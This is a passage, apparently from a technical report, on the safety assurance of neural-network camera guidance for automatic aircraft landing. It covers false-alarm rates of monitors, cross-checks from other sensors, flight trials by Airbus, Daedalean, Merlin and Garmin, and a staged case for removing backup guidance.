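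The image-properties monitor did better on artificially damaged images, but often because it rejected nearly every image. In the heaviest simulated fog, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct images. It missed most errors under moderate frosted blur.

Even a low false-alarm rate per image adds up over a whole approach. With the threshold of 23, the rate is 1 in 100,000 images, so about 0.4% of 400-image approaches would contain at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. If each of those approaches ended in a go-around, the rate of go-arounds from false alarms alone would be about six times today's total rate of 7 in 10,000 flights. These figures depend strongly on calibration. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, about the correction that Valentin and colleagues suggest, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1 in 3,000 images, and roughly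 one approach in eight contains a false alarm.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then larger errors pass. A better remedy is to act only after several rejections in a row and let the Kalman filter bridge the gaps. At five images a second, waiting for three rejections delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, which is acceptable at 1,000 feet but a serious drawback at 50 feet. Waiting also helps only if false alarms are scattered. Cima and colleagues warn that a network used where training data were sparse tends to produce runs of errors. Low sun or a wet runway could likewise cause a run of false alarms.

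High on the approach, a false alarm wastes fuel and time, so a sensitive monitor makes sense. But in the flare, with no pilot or backup guidance, losing the guidance is catastrophic even with a warning. A false alarm that removes good guidance there must therefore be about as rare as a missed error, around one in a billion landings.

The corner test is also weakest in the flare. Once the near corners have left the image, the two far corners give four measurements for six unknowns, which leaves none spare for a check. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain and one measurement is spare.

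### Cross-checks from other sensors

Position information from a source other than the camera image is the natural remedy for the parallel-runway error. The table roughly compares which errors common sensors could catch, assuming that each sensor works normally and that the camera's error is present from the start of the approach.

| Sensor | Parallel runway, 200 m away | 30 m sideways error | Height error in the flare | Main weakness |
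|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | No | No | Only briefly | Need a correct starting position, then drift |
| Radar altimeter | No | No | Yes | Measures only height above the ground below |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Only with a detailed map | Possibly | Yes | Fog, and software that must recognise the runway |
| Satellite navigation with corrections | Yes | Yes | Partly | Jamming and service outages |

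Inertial sensors would detect a sudden 200-metre jump in the camera-based position estimate, but not an error present from the first image. A radar altimeter, which measures height by timing radio pulses reflected from the ground, already helps conventional autoland time the flare, but it can't detect that the aircraft is above the wrong runway.

Satellite navigation is the best cross-check for sideways errors. It is weaker at measuring height, which is one reason Shoouri and colleagues chose a camera, but that matters less here because a radar altimeter can measure height instead. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (2021) describes one way to compare satellite and camera positions. Its method matches the camera image to a map to produce a probability distribution over positions, measures how far this differs from the satellite distribution, and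 limits the influence of whichever source appears faulty. It also calculates an upper bound on the probability of misleading guidance.

But if the camera is meant to replace satellite guidance during an outage, the best cross-check is unavailable when the aircraft needs the camera. The developer could reduce this dependence by using a satellite position 5 km from the runway to confirm that the camera has found the correct one. If the signal then failed, inertial sensors could carry that position forward. In the 16 seconds after the aircraft passes 200 feet, an error of 0.2 metres per second in sideways speed would produce a position error of about 3 metres, which is small enough for the check to detect a 30-metre error in the camera's position estimate. Over several minutes, the drift would be too large for this check to work.

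Combining sensors requires an algorithm to fuse their data, and that algorithm can also fail. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) presents an approach system for air taxis that uses satellite, inertial, barometric and camera data. Its fault tree includes failures of each source and of the fusion algorithm.

### When the monitor shares the camera

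The corner test and a monitor of the network's internal features both use the same lens, picture and network as the guidance they check. In the fault tree's common-cause calculation, this raises the fraction of errors that the network makes and its check misses. In Dario and colleagues' results, the network was wrong on 82% of images under the heaviest simulated image noise, and the monitor of its internal features caught only 6% of those errors. The noise that caused the network's errors had also disturbed the features the monitor relied on.

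A check that runs a different algorithm on the same camera's images is somewhat more independent. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network follows the painted centre line. A monitor stops the aircraft if conventional image processing disagrees with the network, or if GPS and inertial sensors show the aircraft too far to one side. The conventional software won't share the network's training errors, but glare or a dirty lens could cause both to fail. The GPS and inertial check avoids that problem because it doesn't use the camera.

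Cima and colleagues doubt that such monitors can generally replace assurance of the network itself. Recognising a dangerous situation may take a system as complex as the one it monitors, and it might then be better to put that effort into the main system. They also point out that even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the network's failures will be detected, not that they will be rare.

The taxiing monitor can apply the brakes, but an aircraft in the flare needs another guidance source for the last few seconds. If that source is a set of inertial sensors that started from a satellite position, much of the protection against landing on the wrong runway comes from the satellites, so an aircraft that loses the satellite signal early in the approach should go around while it still has enough height.

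## Flight trials and automatic landing systems in service

Some developers have landed real aircraft automatically, and others have flight-tested a neural network's guidance alongside a pilot. News reports tend to call all these systems autonomous or AI-powered, which hides large differences in what the machine-learned part does. The table compares three Airbus research projects, a prototype from the Swiss company Daedalean, an automatic flight system from the US company Merlin, and Garmin Autoland, an emergency system in service on light aircraft.

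| System | What is learned | What supplies position | Who supervises | Landings | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus ATTOL, 2018 to 2020 | Finding the runway in images | Cameras | Test pilots | 30 | None, research only |
| Airbus DragonFly, from 2020 | Probably part of the image processing | Cameras and other sensors | Test pilots | Number not reported | None, research only |
| Airbus Optimate, to 2026 | Parts of navigation and sensor fusion | Cameras, lidar, radar and GPS | Flight crew | None reported | None, research only |
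| Daedalean prototype, 2021 | Finding the runway and measuring its shape | One camera and a runway database | A pilot, who flew the aircraft | 18 or 20 approaches | None |
| Merlin Pilot, 2026 | Understanding radio instructions | Not reported | Not reported | One in public, after hundreds of test flights | Software review completed, not certified |
| Garmin Autoland, since 2019 | Nothing known | Satellite navigation | Nobody required | One documented emergency | FAA and EASA |

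### Airbus from ATTOL to Optimate

Airbus began the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) in June 2018 to test whether an airliner could operate at an airport using image recognition, without an ILS or ground-based satellite corrections. Acubed trained a convolutional network to find the runway. Warwick's *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* reports that in April 2020, software detected the runway's boundary and guided an A350-1000 to an automatic landing.

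Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) explains that about 450 of the project's 500 or so flights only gathered video for developing the algorithms. Six flights tested the automation, with five take-offs and landings each, for a total of 30 landings. Some accounts credit the project with far more, such as AVweb's *Airbus Completes Autonomous Airliner Experiment*, which reports that Airbus flew the A350 500 times without the help of pilots. Even if all 30 landings succeeded without a pilot's help, they would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. The video flights don't provide the missing evidence, because a network tends to do well on images used to develop it. Airbus' announcement also gives no touchdown positions or guidance errors.

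Like Airbus, the C2Land project at the Technical University of Munich has used cameras to land an aircraft. In August 2019, the trade publication AIN (2019) reported the project's vision-assisted automatic landing in a light Diamond DA42.

The next Airbus project, DragonFly, started in November 2020 and was being tested on an A350-1000 by January 2023. It covered automatic diversion in an emergency, automatic landing and help with taxiing (Airbus, 2023). The landing function was meant for flights on which a crew member is incapacitated, according to Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*. Airbus' *Could the humble dragonfly help pilots during flight* (2023) describes the goal as safe automatic landing at any airport worldwide, combining sensors, computer vision and guidance calculations.

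FlightGlobal reports that DragonFly's automatic landings included some in low visibility. A camera is little help in fog, so the other sensors presumably provided much of the guidance, and these landings don't show how well the camera would have done alone.

Optimate has dealt mainly with movement on the ground. Engineers fitted an electric truck with a full A350 cockpit, lidar, radar, cameras and GPS, and drove it around Toulouse airport among real traffic. Its collision-avoidance system treated the truck as if it had the A350's 64.7-metre wingspan. Ground tests with a real A350 began in March 2025. The head of the project told FlightGlobal (2025) that GPS had not proved robust enough for the accuracy they needed, and that they were considering quantum-based sensors instead. This also matters for landing, because satellite navigation is otherwise the best cross-check on a camera's estimate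 of the aircraft's sideways position.

The team planned to fly the A350 from gate to gate in early 2026, with a simulated diversion for bad weather and the crew keeping the final decision. In June 2026 Airbus still described this flight as upcoming. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that the project ended with 500 hours on the tarmac. Those hours add no landings to ATTOL's 30, though they may be valuable taxiing experience.

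In the same June 2026 statement, Airbus described its vision landing application as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". An A350 had landed by camera six years earlier, but certification depends on how rarely the method fails.

### Daedalean's flights with the FAA

Daedalean and the FAA studied a camera-based landing system together from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually candid account of what went wrong in flight. On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights in Florida. A pilot from Avidyne, a maker of aircraft electronics, flew the aircraft while FAA staff observed. The neural networks sent their output only to displays and never steered the aircraft.

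The system worked in four steps:

1. A network searched the whole image for runways, and the system selected the one intended for landing, with some help from GPS.
2. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, examined a small crop of the image. Each estimated six quantities that describe the runway's shape, such as the point on the horizon where its two sides would meet.
3. Software averaged the four answers. If they disagreed, it increased the stated uncertainty.
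4. Conventional software calculated the pose using the runway's width from a database, and a Kalman filter smoothed the result.

Daedalean preferred these six quantities to the four runway corners because trees can hide a corner and the near corners leave the picture before touchdown.

The operational design domain was daylight with at least 4 km of visibility, from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the threshold. At 0.3 nautical miles, an aircraft on a 3-degree path is about 100 feet up. The prototype displayed guidance to touchdown, but Balduzzi and colleagues did not evaluate it below that height.

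On the first approach the system engaged 1.9 nautical miles out, and its guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of GPS. Daedalean measured vertical angles from a point 1 km beyond the threshold and sideways angles from a point 2 km beyond it, so at the 560-metre limit 0.3 degrees corresponds to about 8 metres in height and 13 metres sideways. The runway was 23 metres wide, so an aircraft 13 metres from the centre line would be past its edge. The GPS reference had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the true errors may have been much smaller, but that uncertainty also means the flights can't establish that the guidance was accurate enough to land on.

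### Unseen runways and wrong guidance

Two of the test runways, both at Vero Beach, had never appeared in the training data. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, which reprints the company's announcement, quotes its chief executive as saying that the system detected an unseen runway from almost 5 km. (The announcement converts this to 3 nautical miles, which is 5.6 km.) This is good evidence that the network had learned something about runways in general. But this is beyond the 2-mile limit for guidance, and when a network detects a runway from so far away, its distance estimate can still be wrong by hundreds of metres.

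Closer in, the results on unseen runways were mixed. On two of four approaches to one Vero Beach runway, the parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the correct one. It correctly reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance.

Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches in their summary, but their appendix contains data from twenty. On two of the twenty, the system locked on to something outside the runway and presented wrong guidance as valid. Daedalean had switched off the check for unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues report that a later version easily rejects both cases. This is weaker evidence about how it would handle other unfamiliar scenes, because the engineers already knew about these two failures when they tested the new version.

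Between airports, the system also briefly mistook a river for a runway. Two bridges crossed the river and looked like a runway's two ends.

Another error came from the runway database, which had the wrong width for some runways, so the system calculated the wrong distance and height. If the width entry is 10% too small, the system places the aircraft 10% closer and 10% lower than it is, although the approach angle stays correct. The display drew the detected runway edges over the camera image so that a person could check the fit. A good fit normally means that the pose is right, but the edges still fit perfectly when the width is wrong, so neither a pilot looking at the picture nor a second network using the same database would notice the error.

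The second flight took off shortly before sunset. On the first evening approach to one runway, the system engaged at 1.4 nautical miles, and it engaged later in the approach as the light faded. It did not engage for the final landing, when the light was well outside the operational design domain. The FAA pilots could still see a runway that the system had failed to detect. The camera had a fixed aperture and a very short maximum exposure, so its picture was darker than the pilots' view. In this case at least, the pilot was a more independent backup than a second camera of the same kind would have been.

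### What the project found about assurance

Balduzzi and colleagues were the first to apply the W-shaped process to a landing system and then fly it. They also compared the severity of failures for two uses, one in which the system advises a pilot and one in which it guides an aircraft with no human involvement:

| Failure | Advising a pilot | No human involved |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, and the loss detected | Minor | Minor |
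| Guidance lost, and the loss not detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, and the error detected | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, and the error not detected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Assurance level of the guidance function | C | A |

The milder ratings in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that another landing method exists. Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent cross-check for the catastrophic failures. Their example of full autonomy therefore still has a backup, and an aircraft without one would need harsher ratings.

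They concluded that the image collection was not yet complete enough. When they divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 boxes, about 700 contained images. Most of the empty boxes were combinations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side. The collection also needed more images of bad weather, desert scenery and runways wider than 50 metres.

Estimates of how often the system would lose the runway depend on whether the network's misses are independent. Suppose the network misses the runway in 10% of images, independently, and the system stops tracking after five misses in a row. At six images a second, it would lose the runway in about 1.6% of five-minute tracks. If it stops only after ten misses, the figure falls to about 1.6 in 10 million. But if glare hides the runway for three seconds, the network misses eighteen images in a row, which exceeds both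 limits. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity and say that a full assessment would have to include correlations. Their false detections in flight were systematic, because the network mistook real objects for runways, mostly for lack of data.

They proposed using the system first on small private aircraft, as what the FAA calls non-required safety enhancing equipment. An aircraft can fly legally without such equipment, so a pilot landing in clear daylight loses little if it stops working. The system could help when GPS fails or someone broadcasts false GPS signals. It would assist with landing, the phase in which 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes occur, according to EASA figures cited by Balduzzi and colleagues. The FAA published the work as research, with a notice that it is not FAA policy, and the project did not include any approval of the system.

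### Merlin's landing at Oshkosh

On 17 July 2026, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with Merlin's automatic flight system landed on Runway 27 at the Oshkosh air show in Wisconsin. Walsh (2026), in *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh*, reports that the company believes this was the first autonomous landing by a conventional fixed-wing aircraft in the show's history. Merlin says the system had previously made hundreds of autonomous flights at test sites. Walsh does not say how the aircraft determined its position, who was on board or whether anybody could have taken over.

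*Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority completed the third stage of its software review for two components of Merlin's system in August 2026. One component is the computer that directs the flight path, and the other receives air traffic control messages, generates replies and converts instructions about heading, altitude and speed into commands. The review, which did not certify the system, examined whether Merlin had tested the software against its requirements. The FAA took part so that it could later validate the result in the United States.

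Ryan mentions machine learning only in the communication component, where it interprets speech, so there is no public evidence that a learned component guided the Oshkosh landing. The landing may have relied entirely on conventional navigation, so "AI-powered" describes the whole product and not necessarily the way it finds the runway. Merlin and the New Zealand authority have agreed what evidence regulators will need to evaluate the speech-interpreting machine learning.

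A learned speech component can still affect the flight path indirectly. If it transcribes "three thousand" as "two thousand" in a descent instruction, the flight-control computer may accurately fly the aircraft to the wrong altitude. A controller or a read-back of the instruction might reveal that error in time, but neither would help with a position error in the flare.

### Garmin Autoland in service

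Garmin Autoland takes over when the pilot of a light aircraft can't fly. It gets its position from satellite navigation, so it needs neither an ILS nor a camera. In September 2026 the FAA and EASA approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. Customers had had the aircraft since late 2025, but Autoland needed a separate certification, which came after flights that ran from activation to landing and engine shutdown. At the end of the month, Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* that the FAA had approved it for the Epic, another turboprop.

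On the PC-12 PRO, the system activates if it detects that the pilot is inactive or anyone on board presses a button. It then chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and the aircraft's condition (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). It flies there, communicates with air traffic control, lands, stops and shuts down the engine. Neither Ryan nor Godlewski mentions machine learning. EASA's approval is better evidence that the landing guidance contains none, because the agency does not yet accept machine-learned components at assurance levels A and B.

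The first known emergency activation of Garmin's Autoland system came on 20 December 2025, more than six years after the system was introduced. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there without injuries. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reports Garmin's statement that this was the system's first use in an emergency, and AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the landing.

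The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, The Air Current reports, but the pilots were not incapacitated. They had put on their oxygen masks and, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, let the system continue as a "conservative judgment". King Air Magazine quotes one of the automatic messages, which gave the runway and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Controllers could clear the way, but they had reason to believe that nobody on board could fly the aircraft.

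That landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme, but it is only one landing, and two conscious pilots were watching. The case for the system rests on its certification evidence rather than its record in emergencies.

### Emergency use and routine use

If the only pilot of a light aircraft collapses and no passenger can fly, a crash is likely. A system that lands safely 99 times out of 100 would save almost everyone in that situation, but its crash rate would be unacceptable for daily passenger flights.

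Emergency and routine use differ in what would happen without the system. Let $q$ be the probability of a crash during an automatic landing, $c$ the probability of a crash when the pilot is incapacitated and there is no automatic landing, and $h$ the probability of a crash when a healthy pilot lands. Emergency use reduces risk if $q<c$, and $c$ may be close to 1, whereas routine use reduces risk only if $q<h$, and $h$ is tiny.

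Suppose the system crashes on one landing in 1,000, and the pilot collapses on one flight in a million. Suppose also that healthy pilots crash on one landing in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the effect over a million flights:

| | Emergency use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Landings made by the system | 1 | 1 million |
| Crashes it is meant to prevent | 1 | 1 |
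| Crashes expected with the system | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The same equipment cuts the relevant crashes by a factor of 1,000 in emergencies but increases them by the same factor in routine service. Its record in emergencies therefore can't justify routine use, even if every emergency landing has succeeded.

An emergency system also has an easier task, because it can choose a long runway in good weather and air traffic control will clear other aircraft out of its way. An airliner has to land at its scheduled destination or a planned alternate.

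The main objection to the emergency argument is that the system may activate when nobody needs it. If it did so on one flight in 10,000 and nobody could cancel it, the numbers above imply an extra 0.1 crashes per million flights. That would offset a tenth of the benefit and be 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures on airliners. A pilot's ability to take back control is therefore an important part of the design.

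The King Air had an emergency, but the alternative to an automatic landing was a landing by two conscious pilots wearing oxygen masks, rather than a likely crash. Letting the automation continue may well have been sensible, since the crew could watch it and had one less task. But if healthy crews come to use the system whenever their workload is high, its failure rate should be judged against how well those crews would have landed, rather than against a likely crash.

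The emergency argument could also apply to a learned system. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 representative approaches without a failure, which is realistic. DragonFly's landing function was intended for emergencies. But satellite-based systems already serve this purpose, so a camera would mainly help where satellite guidance is missing or has failed.

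### What supervised flights can show

Engineers could now reproduce each of the Florida failures in a simulator by adding the river and its bridges, narrowing a runway in the database or slowing down the computer. On the Cessna, the first network ran only once every 1.4 seconds, so the system briefly lost the runway in sharp turns. To simulate these problems before the flights, someone would have had to anticipate each one. Real flights also test the camera, computer, database and display together.

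Having a pilot ready to take over makes these flights acceptable, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a pilot takes over on 3 landings out of 100 and all 100 end safely. Without the pilot, there might have been anywhere from zero to three accidents, because some of the takeovers may have been unnecessary. A developer should at least report every takeover and count it as a possible failure. Engineers can then simulate what the aircraft would have done without the takeover, although simulating a camera system requires realistic images. AVweb reports that ATTOL's pilots did not intervene in the later stages of testing, which does not show how often they intervened earlier.

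Supervision also affects which conditions developers test. A pilot who has to catch a camera's mistakes needs to see the runway, so a cautious test programme flies mostly in clear weather, when the camera also works best. The results may be excellent but provide little evidence of how the camera performs in haze, in low sun or on a wet runway at night. Daedalean's evening flight was useful because it went beyond the operational design domain while the pilot could still see.

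Demonstrations provide even less evidence about rare failures. If Merlin's "hundreds" of flights amounted to 300 landings, all with the same software and without a failure or a takeover, they would rule out only failure rates above 1%.

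## What a case for removing the backup would have to show

Flights, simulations and proofs each support only part of the claim that a landing system is safe without a backup. A safety case sets out the whole claim in writing, so that an authority can see what supports each part. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and argument. The evidence supports small claims, and the argument combines these into one main claim about the system.

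Suppose a developer claims that a learned landing system gives misleading guidance on fewer than one in 100,000 daylight approaches, and cites as evidence 300,000 approaches without such an error. The developer also has to show that these approaches resemble the ones in service, that the reference position was accurate enough to reveal an error, and that the network stayed the same throughout.

A defeater is anything that would weaken or overturn such an argument. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". If all 300,000 recorded approaches were to single-runway airports, a defeater for the landing claim is "unless there is a parallel runway". The developer can collect more evidence, limit the claim to single-runway airports, or accept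 the risk and say so. Gohar and colleagues want developers to record where each defeater applies, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should cause engineers to review the defeater.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering three "Overarching Properties" as the basis for approving products that existing standards don't fit. A product that has all three would be acceptable, however its developer showed this. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the full definitions, which amount to the following:

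- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely record what the product needs to do, including the needs that the safety assessment identified.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A landing system would lack intent if nobody had written down how it should choose between parallel runways. It would lack correctness if the requirements covered rain but the network misjudged the position of wet runways. It would lack innocuity if the network had also learned to react to hangars, so that a new hangar could change its output.

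NASA's original description of the properties is not official guidance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that they are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, so developers would have to refine them for each use. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate because it leaves room for new technology. They list case studies, including one on a camera-based landing guidance system.

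Some of those case studies also support the critics. One, on a network that monitors the battery of a flight recorder's backup power supply, established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data might not have represented real use. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied the properties to a network that identifies which lights are connected to an aircraft computer, and found several defeaters. The properties seem good at exposing gaps in a safety case, but there is less evidence that they help close them.

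### A runway-alignment system at level A

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, applied the properties to a network whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers at GE carried out the study with FAA sponsorship, but it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and its task is narrower than landing. It keeps the aircraft's nose pointed along the runway centre line while the aircraft slows down after touchdown.

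Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit. A filter in each unit blocks images unlike the training data, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the runway. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues identified failure conditions at three levels. The aircraft can lose its steering or steer wrongly. The three camera units together can supply no correction or a misleading one. Inside a unit, the network can give a wrong answer because the image is slightly noisy or tilted, or the filter can block images because something has changed, such as the camera's calibration. The filter therefore turns some misleading guidance into lost guidance, but Paul and colleagues classed both as catastrophic, whether or not a person can override the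 autopilot. They assumed this severity to make the exercise demanding, and lost guidance would probably merit a lower class if a pilot could steer by hand.

They also count any network output that could contribute to a failure of the aircraft as a failure condition, even if the network is working as designed. This is right for landing, because a network with no fault can still place the runway 30 metres too far left.

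The example uses an existing network trained on about 179,000 flight-simulator images. All the images show one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, from a camera on the right wing. Software shrinks each image to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. On the test images, the network's mean squared error was about five times as large at night as during the day.

Paul and colleagues set out the premises that a developer would have to support with evidence, and list open questions. They do not claim to have shown that this system is safe. The table compares the main premises with the example.

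| Property | What the argument needs | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Complete requirements that engineers can check, and training data that match the operating conditions | Any accuracy limit, or a requirement to measure distance from the centre line |
| Correctness | Tests of the finished network on separate, representative data | Images of a second runway, and an efficient way to test whether data are representative |
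| Innocuity | A list of all dangerous failure conditions, with a remedy for each | Proof that the list is complete, and a robust way to detect wrong answers in use |

The argument also assumes that software processes the camera images the same way during training, testing and flight. Another open question is how to assign a network a failure probability, as engineers do for a conventional sensor. They can't complete the fault tree without one.

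The innocuity argument is the most relevant to removing the backup. Engineers usually can't identify which part of a network serves no requirement, so Paul and colleagues argue indirectly that if the safety assessment has found every dangerous failure condition, and a requirement addresses each one, then no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that every such condition has been found. They also accept that the network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image, and that nothing inside the unit can catch this. The flight management system therefore has to handle these errors by announcing a failure when all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

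That comparison counts as a backup here, but a weak one. If the three units use the same network, one misleading scene can give all of them the same wrong answer without triggering the alarm. Ten cycles at five per second take two seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 120 knots covers about 120 metres. The alarm also doesn't correct the aircraft's path, and nobody is on board to do so. Paul and colleagues chose the rule only as a simple illustration, but any replacement would have the same role. Their argument for innocuity relies on something outside the network catching its errors, so removing the backup removes that support.

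### Five steps towards landing alone

A developer will probably present the case for landing without a backup in stages. The steps below are an illustrative order in which evidence from one role could support the next. The first three roles come from published proposals. The fourth has flown only in research, and no developer has published a plan for bringing the fifth into service. The approach counts follow from the severity targets, not from any proposal.

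| Step | Role of the learned system | Evidence needed to begin | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records its output silently while an ILS steers | Tests showing that it cannot affect the controls or displays | EASA's draft guidance, according to a blog post |
| 2 | Advises a pilot flying by hand in daylight | 300,000 recorded approaches without misleading guidance, and trials with pilots | Daedalean and the FAA's roadmap |
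| 3 | Adds a position source to ILS or satellite guidance | Records of how often both sources are wrong together, and a low false-alarm rate | Airbus |
| 4 | Steers to touchdown in clear weather while a pilot watches | Evidence equivalent to 30 million approaches, and proof that pilots can catch errors in the flare | Research flights only |
| 5 | Lands with no independent guidance and no pilot able to intervene | Evidence for a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹, without relying on an outside check | No published plan |

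The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) provides a precedent for approval in stages. It covers how airlines obtain and keep authorisation for Category I, II and III landings. But the equipment criteria for low-visibility landing in the FAA's *AC 20-191* are tailored to ILS and GBAS, so a camera system would need its own.

The number of approaches in step 2 assumes that misleading guidance is classed as major. A developer who adopted Dalla Corte's looser limit for a purely advisory network would need far fewer.

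In step 3, the safest arrangement is for the ILS to steer and the network to check it. Their disagreements also provide information, unavailable from any earlier step, about whether the two sources fail together. If the network errs once in 10,000 approaches, 30 million approaches would contain about 3,000 errors. If the ILS was correct every time the network erred, the developer could claim that fewer than 0.1% of the network's errors coincide with an ILS error, but the fault tree needed about 0.002%. The developer would have to justify the remaining reduction with an argument about physical causes, for example that glare in a lens cannot bend a radio beam.

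Step 4 is the first step that EASA blocks by refusing assurance levels A and B. The figure of 30 million approaches applies only if the developer can justify classifying an error in the flare as hazardous rather than catastrophic.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe reaching demanding targets gradually, which they call bootstrapping. At first only a few aircraft carry the system, so it needs to be reliable only for their landings over the next year. Each year without failure then supports a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) credits Bishop and colleagues with formalising this idea for self-driving cars.

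Bootstrapping depends on strong confidence before the first flight. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then completes $n$ landings without failure. Even under the worst assumption about the other 5%, it has about a 96% chance of completing another $10n$ without failure. If they instead start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance is only about 9%. Nearly all of the 96% comes from the initial confidence. Engineers know that runway networks make errors, so they can't start with 95% confidence that there are no dangerous faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby caution that learned systems may not qualify for this method.

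*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests pairing the learned system with a simpler safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Their confidence then depends on the subsystem. For landing, the subsystem could be a comparison with ILS or satellite guidance. This would make bootstrapping plausible as long as the comparison remains, but step 5 removes it.

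Step 5 must also satisfy the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. If the network's output alone can cause a crash, the developer could show that parts inside the system fail independently and catch each other's errors, but the system would then still have a backup. Otherwise, the developer would have to get the authority to treat the network like conventional level A software, and no authority has accepted a development process for networks at that level.

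### From ILS runways to unequipped ones

Silent operation beside an ILS doesn't test the system at the airports where a camera would be most useful. Those airports more often have narrow runways, worn paint and nearby trees, while runways with an ILS tend to be long and wide, with approach lights and full markings. From 2 km away, a 2-pixel error in apparent width shifts the estimated distance by about 174 metres on a runway 23 metres wide, like the one in Daedalean's Florida tests, compared with 89 metres on a 45-metre runway.

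The ILS also keeps the aircraft close to the correct path, so the camera rarely captures the runway from the positions where its own errors would put the aircraft. In simulation, Shoouri and colleagues found failures that appeared only when the camera's output steered the aircraft.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a safe record in one setting supports a safety claim in another. In its example, 200 failure-free trials in the new setting alone give 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises this only to about 90%, and further old trials add very little. The example is also favourable, because adverse conditions are less common in the new setting (9% of cases instead of 14%). They would probably be more common after a move from ILS runways to unequipped ones.

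A developer should therefore count approaches separately for each kind of runway. If all 300,000 failure-free approaches were at airports with ILS and another 300 were at airports without it, those 300 would rule out only failure rates above 1% at airports without ILS.

Satellite guidance offers a partial solution. More than a thousand US airports have an LPV approach but no ILS, so aircraft could run the camera silently there too. LPV guidance doesn't cover the last 200 feet, but engineers could get an accurate reference for the flare by recording the raw satellite signals and correcting them after the flight with data from a nearby ground station. Satellite guidance would not help at runways where terrain rules out an LPV approach, which are also likely to be among the hardest for a camera.

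### Stopping, going back and changing the network

A staged plan needs rules for returning to an earlier stage, and the developer should write them before the flights begin, when there is no pressure to excuse a failure. No published rules exist for this sequence, so those below are only a suggestion.

After one confirmed case of misleading guidance that could have led to an accident, every aircraft with the same network returns to the previous step until engineers have explained the failure. One case doesn't prove that the failure rate is too high, because a system exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁵ has a 30% chance of at least one failure in 35,000 approaches. The chance of at least two is less than 5%, so the network should go back to silent operation if a second failure occurs within 35,000 approaches.

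Changes such as a new camera, repainted markings, an updated runway database or a rise in the number of images the monitor rejects should trigger a review even if nothing has gone wrong. Gohar and colleagues want developers to attach triggers of this kind to each defeater. A review may affect only one airport, but a fault in the network affects the whole fleet.

A retrained network should start again at step 1, but it need not start from nothing. It can run silently beside the old version on the same approaches. It can fail only where the old version also fails or where the old version succeeds, so

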